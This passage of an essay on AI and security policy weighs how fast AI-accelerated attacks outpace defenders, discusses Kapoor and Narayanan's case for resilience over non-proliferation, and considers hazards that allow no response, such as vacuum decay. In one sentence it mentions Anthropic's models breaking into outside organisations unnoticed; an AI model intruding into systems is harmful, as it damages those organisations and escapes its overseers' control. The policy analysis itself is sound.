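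Suppose a new kind of attack appears every 24 months and defenders need six months to deploy protection. The world is then exposed a quarter of the time. If AI makes new attacks appear every 2.4 months and defenders still need six months, the world is always exposed. If AI also makes defenders ten times faster, the world is still exposed only a quarter of the time. Software companies may be able to speed up that much, but hospitals replace old equipment slowly. People can also be slow to notice an attack, as they were when Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations.

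Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They write that an attacker does not have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They expect non-proliferation to fail because it cannot be enforced, but resilience, the policy they prefer, could also fail because nobody carries it out.

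The two policies conflict less than the dispute makes it seem. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing a model before its release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access may help in the short run. If limiting access gives defenders only a few months, its value depends on whether hospitals and power companies repair their systems in that time.

### Hazards that allow no response

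Some hypothetical hazards, such as vacuum decay set off by a particle collider, would kill everyone before anyone could detect them. In the formula, g and e would both be 1, so the chance of extinction would equal c, the chance that people trigger the hazard. Spending on sequencing or shelters would not change that chance.

Small trials would not protect against a sudden, global and irreversible hazard, which has no small version. Physicists could check the safety of colliders against cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions naturally, but no such check is possible for a technology with no natural equivalent. If that technology carried this kind of hazard, the only protection would be not to build it, and people who had not noticed the hazard would have no particular reason to hold back.
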